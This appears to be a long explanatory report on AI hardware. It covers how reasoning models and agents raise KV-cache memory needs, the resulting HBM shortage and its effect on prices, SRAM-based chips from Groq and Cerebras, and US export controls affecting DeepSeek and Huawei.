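Running AI models for users now takes far more memory than it did when chatbots gave short, direct answers. This change has helped move the main bottleneck in chip manufacturing from TSMC's packaging lines to the factories that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The shortage has raised the prices of phones and PCs. Memory makers expect the shortage to last until 2030, while several analysts expect prices to fall in 2028.

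### More tokens per task

Early chatbots answered immediately, in perhaps 300 tokens. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, first work through the problem in writing, often for thousands of tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, notes that these models depend on the extra length for their better answers.

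An agent goes through many rounds of this. To fix a bug, it reads some files, edits the code, runs the tests and reads the error messages, and all of that text stays in front of the model at the next step. Fifty steps of 2,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning adds more, because the model makes several attempts at each problem. With 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 1,000 problems, a single round of training requires 160 million tokens. (These numbers are only illustrative, since developers rarely publish token counts per task.)

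Decoding these tokens is memory-bound, and reading the KV cache becomes a larger part of the work as the text grows. A chatbot that writes 300 tokens after a prompt of 1,700 reads its cache 300 times, at an average length of about 1,850 tokens. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens reads its cache 100,000 times, at an average length of about 50,000 tokens. The agent writes 333 times as many tokens but reads about 9,000 times as much cache.

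### How much memory one conversation takes

Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, shows how large the cache can get. For every token it stores a key and a value in each of its 126 layers. Each key or value consists of eight lists of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

This matches the figure of about 516 KB per token that Zhao and colleagues give. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, therefore takes up

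128,000 × 516 KB ≈ 66 gigabytes.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of HBM, enough for four such caches if it stored nothing else. But the model's weights take up another 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. They fit on three of these chips, leaving 54 gigabytes, which is too little for the cache of even one full-length conversation.

Eight Blackwell Ultras leave 1,494 gigabytes for caches. The table gives the best case for such a server, assuming each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reads 8 terabytes per second.

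| Tokens in each conversation | Cache per conversation (gigabytes) | Conversations that fit | Tokens per second, all users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1,447 | 25,000 |
| 32,000 | 16.5 | 90 | 2,500 |
| 128,000 | 66 | 22 | 620 |

Calculation speed limits the server's output in the first row, and memory bandwidth limits it in the other two. With 22 conversations, the chips use each weight they fetch for 22 tokens, but they would have to use it for about 310 to keep their arithmetic units busy. A developer whose users move from short chats to long tasks therefore needs about 40 times as many servers for the same number of tokens.

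Llama 3.1 is an extreme case. Newer attention designs shrink the cache, and DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 70 KB per token. Zhao and colleagues still write that the memory needs of language models grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the HBM capacity of chips grows by less than 50%. The 1,000% figure must refer to what models could use if memory were unlimited, because memory purchases have grown much more slowly.

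### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. To make it, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes into a finished wafer and fills them with metal. The manufacturer then grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, cuts it into dies, and bonds eight or 12 of them on top of a logic die. Each of Blackwell Ultra's eight stacks holds 36 gigabytes in 12 layers and delivers about a terabyte per second.

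HBM is fast because it has many connections to the processor. An ordinary DDR5 module, the current type for PCs and servers, has 64 data lines, while an HBM stack of this generation has 1,024. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so HBM needs advanced packaging.

HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Its vertical connections and wide interface take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking adds losses because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working after bonding, only 0.98¹² ≈ 78% of 12-layer stacks work. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026) puts the wafer area at three or more times that of ordinary DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) gives a similar ratio for manufacturing cost.

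Every gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. According to a Samsung executive cited in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), HBM could make up nearly 30% of all DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% the year before. If these are shares of wafers, about 10 of every 100 wafers would move from ordinary memory to HBM. Ordinary memory output would fall from 240 units to 210, while HBM output would rise from 20 to 30. The same number of wafers would then produce 12.5% less ordinary memory and about 8% less memory in total.

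Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM and nearly all of its HBM. Earlier gluts drove most of their competitors out of the market. Ordinary DRAM is a standard product with high fixed costs, so manufacturers keep their factories running even when prices fall below the full cost of production. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. A newcomer to HBM would need a modern DRAM process, years of experience with stacking, and approval from customers such as Nvidia, which test each supplier's stacks for months.

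SK Hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to Nomura figures cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But the research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026).

### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Epoch AI's Somala (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. Their spending on all components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, so HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

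For each chip, the researchers estimated the cost of four groups of components and multiplied it by the number of those chips made each quarter. The ranges in the table are wide because they show a component's share when its cost is at one end of its 90% interval and all other costs are at the opposite end of theirs.

| Component | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
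| HBM | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Other | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The two ranges for HBM overlap, so the table alone does not show that its share rose. But an error in the assumed price of HBM would probably push both estimates in the same direction, which makes the rise more certain than either level. The growth in HBM per chip is further evidence of a rise. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and Epoch AI notes that Blackwell Ultra has more than twice as much. The shares cover only components, while the price of an accelerator also includes design, assembly and the designer's profit.

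### Why HBM prices rose late

HBM was in short supply for years before its price moved much. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) quotes the company as saying its HBM had been sold out since 2023. Yet S&P Global (2026) reported in January that analysts expected HBM prices to rise that year by only 1% at SK Hynix, 8% at Samsung and 22% at Micron, while the price of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM was expected to rise by 78%.

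As HBM took up more wafers, ordinary DRAM became scarce. Its price rose before HBM's because manufacturers change ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but negotiate HBM prices only once a year. By spring 2026, according to TechInsights, a gigabyte of HBM sold for about as much as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, though it cost three times as much to make.

That gave the manufacturers a strong position in the talks for 2027. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* explains that server memory had become more profitable than HBM, so a manufacturer could threaten to move wafers back to server memory if a customer refused to pay more. In June 2026, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, from TrendForce's memory research service DRAMeXchange, predicted that HBM contract prices would rise several-fold in 2027.

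By November, TrendForce expected HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or $6,900 to $12,700 for 288 gigabytes.

Higher prices also reduce the amount of compute a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that the large cloud companies would spend 47% of their capital budgets on memory and storage chips in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total budgets growing by 50%. For every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go to everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 the total would rise to $150, but only $48 would be left for everything else. A 9% fall in all other spending seems hard to believe, and the estimate may prove too high if memory prices flatten in 2027. Even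 so, forecasts that assume compute will grow as fast as budgets will overstate the growth.

### Sold-out factories

In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%. SK Hynix (2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), the company has these agreements with 14 customers and calls its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029.

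"Sold out" overstates sales, because it includes volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix also says customers ask for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Buyers often over-order in a shortage to try to get enough, so true demand may be lower. The agreements are stronger evidence of demand, because they require deposits and keep prices within an agreed range.

The other two manufacturers describe a similar market. Samsung has contracts for all the HBM it plans to make in 2027 and for most of its memory capacity through 2029, according to Korean press reports relayed by Dir.bg's *Samsung почти разпродаде паметта си до 2029 г*. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

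Some customers have started to redesign their products because of the shortage. SK Hynix executives said on the company's October earnings call that buyers were moving from 12-layer stacks to eight-layer ones to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). With eight stacks per accelerator, 960 memory dies are enough for ten accelerators using 12-layer stacks, or 15 using eight-layer stacks. Each accelerator then has a third less memory, although SK Hynix says that larger dies in the next generation will make up for much of this. Building 15 accelerators instead of ten also takes 50% more processor dies and packaging, which puts some of the supply pressure back on TSMC.

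Several companies plan to open new capacity in 2027, but DRAMeXchange expects production to increase meaningfully only in the second half of that year, with substantial output in 2028. SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first factory of a much larger complex in Yongin will follow. Another plant, costing $13 billion, is due to start only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

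Memory manufacturers are expanding slowly partly by choice. IDC (2026) lists "deliberate supply discipline" among the causes of the shortage, meaning that manufacturers put profit ahead of volume. According to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), the company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, but to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of that payout comes from a one-off investment gain. SK Hynix is also building the shells of its new factories early but equipping them in stages, so that it can slow down if demand weakens.

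### The effect on phones and PCs

Makers of consumer electronics compete for the same wafers on much thinner profit margins. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will rise 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026, and reports that AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM this year. Micron has stopped selling memory directly to consumers. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit for a home PC costs about $675 in the United States, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

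People are buying fewer computers as a result. According to IDC figures cited by HK01, worldwide PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20% below their earlier level, mainly because of higher prices. HK01 also reports that manufacturers are giving up phones and laptops that used to sell for less than $400, since they earn too little on them to absorb the cost of memory. Memory has raised the total cost of parts for flagship phones by 15 to 30%.

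Dir.bg reports that even Apple, which used to prefer short contracts because they left it room to bargain, is negotiating a four- to five-year deal with Samsung. Smaller manufacturers can't offer the volumes or deposits that such contracts require, so they have to buy what remains.

### Scarcity until 2030

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It argues that AI spending is spreading from a few large companies to ordinary businesses and governments, while new factories take years to build and finer manufacturing processes are getting harder to master. A year earlier, the company expected the shortage to last only through 2027. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, also predicts tight DRAM supply through 2030, with no real rebalancing before 2028.

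Past memory shortages ended in gluts, but HBM differs from earlier products in ways that might prevent another. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that the memory market is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. Manufacturers make it for particular customers and can't easily sell it elsewhere, so they have good reason to wait for firm orders. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) says long contracts are replacing the old boom and bust, at least for now.

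### Another glut

In the usual memory cycle, high prices lead every manufacturer to build new factories at once. The factories open two or three years later, often just as demand slows, and prices collapse. During the last collapse, the industry held 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023, and conditions returned to normal only by 2024, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*.

TrendForce now expects the price of ordinary DRAM to level off in the second half of 2027 and to fall from the first quarter of 2028. Digitec's *Trendforce* summarises the reasons: makers of consumer electronics can hardly afford further price increases, Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, limits on electricity could slow construction of American data centres, and Nvidia may lend less to the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. In TrendForce's pessimistic case, server makers also run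 down their stocks, and prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

Other analysts predict a turn at various dates and of very different sizes:

- GF Securities expects the contract price of DRAM to halve from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, with a possible range from a 25% to a 75% fall, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* (2026).
- BNK, a South Korean brokerage, expects SK Hynix's operating profit to fall by 89% in 2028, UNIAN's *Кінець дефіциту* (2026) reports. It argues that cloud companies bought memory for data centres that were not ready to open.
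- The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow in 2027 but the market to keep growing until a possible pullback in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*.

Investors have become nervous too. Even after record results, SK Hynix's share price was just over 50% below its mid-year peak.

### Which forecast is more plausible

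The two sides disagree less than it seems. Digitec points out that TrendForce's forecast is for ordinary DRAM prices, while the manufacturers are referring to all memory, including HBM. Prices can also fall while supply remains tight. GF Securities equates a 75% drop with a return to the price before the AI boom, about $4 per gigabyte, so DRAM would still cost twice that if its price halved. The manufacturers also benefit from predictions of scarcity, which strengthen their negotiating position.

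HBM looks almost certain to stay scarce through 2027, because SK Hynix and Samsung have settled their contracts for that year and no new factory can add much supply before 2028. The case that the shortage will last until 2030 is much weaker. SK Hynix's agreements leave up to half of its 2028 capacity uncovered, and it is fitting out its factories in stages, which it would have little reason to do if it were sure of four more years of rising demand.

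The shortages of ordinary DRAM and HBM will probably ease together because both products draw on the same supply of wafers, which is also why they became scarce together. If the price of ordinary DRAM falls while HBM stays expensive, manufacturers will move wafers to HBM until the price difference shrinks. This is faster than building factories, although it also requires enough equipment for stacking and testing.

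Whether cheaper memory means faster growth in compute depends on why the price falls. If demand keeps rising steadily but new factories add supply faster, accelerators will become cheaper and more plentiful. If memory prices fall because cloud companies cut their spending, those companies will be buying fewer accelerators. Most of the reasons TrendForce gives for a possible fall in prices are of the second kind.

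Redesigning models to use less memory could also ease the shortage sooner than any new factory could. In the example of the eight-chip server, a model that stored half as much cache per token would fit 45 full-length conversations instead of 22. Developers would need to train such a model, but they could run it on the same chips. They might then use the freed memory for longer tasks, in which case demand for HBM would fall by much less than half.

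## Groq and Cerebras chips that run models from on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, make chips that run models from SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself, instead of HBM. These chips can answer a single user many times faster than GPUs, but they have much less memory and can serve fewer users at once. Nvidia signed a $20 billion agreement with Groq in December 2025, and OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras.

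### Fast memory that needs a lot of silicon

SRAM usually stores each bit in six transistors and can deliver it almost immediately. DRAM is slower, but it needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it fits far more data into the same area.

Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). According to Nvidia, the current version, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU as having 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. The LPU has almost seven times the bandwidth but less than 0.2% of the capacity.

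A large model therefore has to run on hundreds of LPUs, which could spend more time coordinating than calculating. In an ordinary network, the hardware chooses a route for each message and resolves conflicts when two messages need the same link. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into machine instructions, plans all of this in advance. The chip has no branching, so the compiler knows in which clock cycle each result will be ready and when it will reach the next chip. According to Nvidia, an LPU can send a piece of a matrix product as soon as it has filled 320 bytes, without waiting for the rest. A rack called LPX connects 256 LPUs in this way, which together have 128 gigabytes of SRAM.

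Cerebras gets more SRAM onto one chip by leaving the wafer whole. TSMC prints 84 identical dies on it, and wiring crosses the strips where a saw would normally cut them apart. The resulting chip, the WSE-3, is about 21.5 centimetres on each side and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Cerebras (2026) gives the SRAM's bandwidth as 21,600 terabytes per second. At six transistors per bit, the SRAM uses about 2.1 trillion of the chip's 4 trillion transistors.

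Every wafer has defects, which would normally ruin a chip this size. According to *Cerebras*, an analysis by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company puts 970,000 small cores on each wafer and uses 900,000 of them. Each batch of wafers gets its own upper layers of wiring to bypass the faulty cores, which makes nearly every wafer usable. Connections to other wafers are a weak point, at only 150 gigabytes per second.

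### Holding a 70-billion-parameter model

At eight bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. Storing it in on-chip memory requires 140 LPUs with 0.5 gigabytes each, or two wafers with 44 gigabytes each.

| | Groq 3 LPU | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip (gigabytes) | 0.5 | 44 | 288 |
| Bandwidth per chip (terabytes per second) | 150 | 21,600 | 8 |
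| Chips needed for the weights | 140 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to read all weights once (microseconds) | 3.3 | 3.2 | 8,750 |
| Memory left for KV caches (gigabytes) | 0 | 18 | 218 |

Reading the weights limits the GPU to about 114 tokens per second for one user. By the same calculation, the SRAM chips could produce about 300,000, but they are far slower than that because each layer of the model has to wait for the previous one and the chips have to exchange results.

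The practical speed gain is still large. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, also from SemiAnalysis, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate that Cerebras's CS-3 system, which contains one WSE-3, produces about 2,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models, compared with about 100 for Blackwell GPUs serving a reasonable number of users. Splitting a model among many GPUs can also make it run faster, but coordination then takes up more of the time.

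The cost per user depends mainly on the KV cache. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller version of the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section, stores about 328 KB per token, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up 10.5 gigabytes. One Blackwell Ultra can hold 20 such conversations alongside the weights. Two wafers can hold one, and a full LPX rack, which has 58 gigabytes left after the weights are loaded, can hold five.

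Xie and colleagues estimate that the components of a CS-3 and its separate memory server cost about $450,000. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that, while custom masks, power delivery and cooling add much more. The components for two systems cost about $900,000, and together the systems can hold only one long conversation at a time. If each conversation had only 2,000 tokens, they could hold 27 at once, at a component cost of about $33,000 per conversation.

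Cost per token rises less than cost per user, because a user who gets answers 20 times faster frees the hardware sooner for someone else. Cerebras can also move the caches of waiting users to ordinary memory. But larger models are still expensive to serve. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues calculate that 256 simultaneous requests would need about 40 wafers, over $20 million of equipment and a megawatt of power, or about $78,000 and 4 kilowatts per request.

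Some customers will pay more for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that it advertised as 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, spent 80% of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026. But this is only one firm, and people who wait for code to appear on a screen may value speed more than those who run jobs overnight.

### Makers' benchmarks and outside tests

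Most published speeds come from the manufacturers, but Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services, tested an LPX rack running Google's Gemma 4 31B. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000-token prompts and 3,382 with 10,000-token prompts. Each token took about 290 microseconds, and an LPU can read its entire SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, so the chips spent very little time waiting for memory.

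Outsiders made the measurement, but Nvidia supplied the system and ran it in its own data centre. Nvidia says it is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, apparently a public Cerebras CS-3 service. That service may have to share its hardware among many customers, so the comparison could favour Nvidia. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) also gives 11,000 tokens per second for a whole rack on the same model. If the conditions were similar, the rack's 256 chips served only about three users at full speed.

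Cerebras claims that its new CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. The CS-4 puts three wafers in a rack and runs them at twice the clock speed, and Cerebras says it is up to twice as fast as the CS-3. But the company had already claimed 3,000 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, so the gain on that model is closer to 1.5-fold.

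The company's claim of up to ten times the throughput per watt is harder to believe. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, because power consumption per wafer nearly doubles along with the speed. Their scepticism is somewhat more credible because SemiAnalysis's coverage of the product is otherwise favourable, and its founder endorses the CS-4 in Cerebras's press release.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

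SRAM speeds up decode but helps little with prefill, so operators increasingly run the two phases on different chips. A GPU processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the SRAM chip, which generates the answer. For a 32,000-token prompt, the 10.5-gigabyte cache would take about 0.07 seconds to reach a CS-3 over its 150-gigabyte-per-second connection.

That transfer is fast enough, but the cache then takes up scarce SRAM. Nvidia's system can also leave the cache in HBM. The GPU then continues to compute attention during decode, while the LPUs compute the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights and are the same for all users. But data must travel to the other rack and back in every layer. If each trip took 2 microseconds, the latency Cerebras gives for direct links between wafers, travel alone would take 0.32 milliseconds per token in an 80-layer model and limit the speed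 to about 3,100 tokens per second.

A third method uses two models. The LPUs run a small model that predicts the next few tokens, and the GPUs run a large model that checks all the predictions in parallel. Each type of chip keeps its own cache, and only the predicted tokens travel between them.

All three methods require the buyer to decide in advance how many chips of each type to order. Xie and colleagues point out that the best ratio changes. Reasoning models increased the need for decode by making answers longer, while agents that reuse stored prompts reduced the need for prefill. An owner of GPUs can reassign them when the ratio changes, but a buyer with too many SRAM chips can't use the extras efficiently on prompts.

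### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

Nvidia signed an agreement with Groq on Christmas Eve 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* reports that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and that roughly 90% of Groq's staff were to move to Nvidia. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026. According to 3DTested (2026), the LPU displaced one of Nvidia's own chips from the company's plans.

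The LPX rack stands beside Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. In August Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud company to adopt it. ServeTheHome reports a gain of up to fivefold over Rubin alone at the highest speeds per user. However, total output per watt falls as the LPUs take over more of the work, so GPUs are still better for customers who can accept slower responses.

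### OpenAI's purchase from Cerebras

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Cerebras is to provide up to 750 megawatts of capacity in stages through 2028. The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026) reports that Cerebras will build or lease the data centres and sell OpenAI access as a cloud service. The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The deal was originally worth over US$10 billion, and later reports put it at $20 billion or more. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* adds that the agreement includes a $1 billion loan and warrants, which are rights to buy shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also an early investor in Cerebras, so the purchase does not purely reflect the chip's merits.

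OpenAI has used Cerebras systems to run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that produces over 1,000 tokens per second according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026). In August, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster tier for GPT-5.6 Sol. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reports that Cerebras still lacked the capacity for a broad launch as of November.

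By the end of September, Cerebras had delivered less capacity than its contract with OpenAI required. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German report on the company's results, says OpenAI has been earning credits since 1 October and the delays could last into 2027. After 90 days, the parties can cancel the affected portion. This rule may apply to about 5% of the contract's value, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026).

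Cerebras's cloud business brought in $145 million in the third quarter, or $580 million a year at that rate. A $20 billion contract spread evenly over three years would bring in about $6.7 billion a year, more than 11 times as much. The company says it has secured about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027.

Chief executive Andrew Feldman blames the delay on land, power connections and construction, not on chips. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Cerebras's shares fall, claims that the wafers fail after about two years of use. Both have a financial interest in their claims, and only long-term operating data could show how reliable the wafers are.

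### Whether SRAM chips escape the shortages

Neither chip uses HBM. Cerebras doesn't need CoWoS because its dies stay together on the wafer and the company does its own packaging. Groq's LPU has less reason to use CoWoS, since the main purpose would be to connect HBM. Samsung makes the LPU on a 4-nanometre process, according to 3DTested, so the chip also reduces Nvidia's dependence on TSMC.

TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers on a 5-nanometre process. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, 750 megawatts would power at most 30,000 wafers, or 10,000 a year over three years. That yearly number is about 0.3% of the world's advanced logic supply in 2025. TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre equipment could make these wafers harder to get, but Cerebras needs relatively few.

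Both systems still need ordinary DRAM. An LPX rack has 12 terabytes, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, and each CS-3 has a memory server with 6 terabytes. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate for the CS-3 and its server from $350,000 to $450,000 because memory prices rose. If GPUs handle the prompts, they also need HBM and CoWoS.

SRAM could not replace HBM across the industry. A million Blackwell Ultras have 288 million gigabytes of HBM. Storing the same amount in SRAM would take about 6.5 million Cerebras wafers, roughly twice the number of advanced logic wafers the world produced in 2025. Operators could manage with less memory because faster chips finish each request sooner, but speed alone would not make up the difference.

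Newer manufacturing processes do little to increase SRAM capacity. Each half of an SRAM cell keeps the other in its current state, so their transistors must match closely, and very small transistors vary too much. Designers therefore can't shrink the cells as much as other circuits. The trade site gentic.news, citing SemiAnalysis, reports no gain in SRAM density from 5 to 3 nanometres. Cerebras kept the 5-nanometre wafer for the CS-4, so capacity stayed at 44 gigabytes. For the later CS-6, it plans to stack DRAM on the wafer, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That would add memory but make Cerebras more dependent on DRAM manufacturers.

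### Etched's transformer-only chip

Groq and Cerebras chips can run many kinds of neural network if someone writes the software. Etched, a Californian start-up, has taken a greater risk with Sohu, a chip it announced in June 2024. Sohu has the transformer's pattern of matrix multiplications built into its circuits and omits the hardware that other networks need, which leaves more room for arithmetic.

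Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce over 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B across all users, compared with about 23,000 for eight of Nvidia's H100s. At two operations per parameter for each token, each Sohu chip would have to sustain 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than four times the H100's eight-bit peak, on a TSMC process of a similar generation. The claim needs an independent test.

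A design begun in 2023 depends on transformers remaining dominant until about 2029, based on the development and payback times that Hooker cites. If a recurrent network such as xLSTM replaced them, GPU owners could switch by changing their software, but owners of Sohu chips would need new hardware. Smaller changes, such as the compressed KV caches and four-bit number formats that developers have adopted, could also cause trouble, because a fixed circuit can't take full advantage of a method its designers did not anticipate.

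This matters less to a buyer if the speed advantage is large. If one Sohu did the work of 20 H100s, it might pay for itself before other architectures replaced transformers. With only a twofold advantage, it would need years of steady use to pay for itself, and a GPU would be the safer purchase.

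## DeepSeek and Huawei under export controls

Chinese companies have much less choice of hardware than the buyers of these chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, including accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make both. DeepSeek has responded with models that need less memory and less communication between chips. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs accelerators that Chinese factories can produce. The two companies now work closely together, but DeepSeek has so far used Huawei's chips for less of its training than many reports suggest.

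### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its first rule covered chips that combined a high arithmetic rate with links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic rate but cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

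A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could perform 148 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/s, less than a sixth of the H100's rate. Its memory was faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second. The H20 needs only 37 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it is poor at training but good at decode.

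| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast links, and for tools that make advanced logic and memory |
| October 2023 | Limits based on arithmetic alone, also for Chinese companies' purchases abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 |
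| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese companies |

In August 2025 the US government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. It then moved to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China cannot exceed half of those to American customers, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

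Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licences. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's US-approved allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

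Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but did not explain why. US rules still allow licences for the H200. The halt should also cover the H20, which is another Hopper chip.

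Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served customers in China. The November 2026 rule targets this business. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

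A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. For the H100 this is about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so a total processing performance of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was trained on nearly three times as much hardware.

The same rule requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule also tightens checks on foundries, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips through an intermediary.

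### How DeepSeek-V3 used limited hardware

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues describe how the company fitted the model to the chips' limited memory and links.

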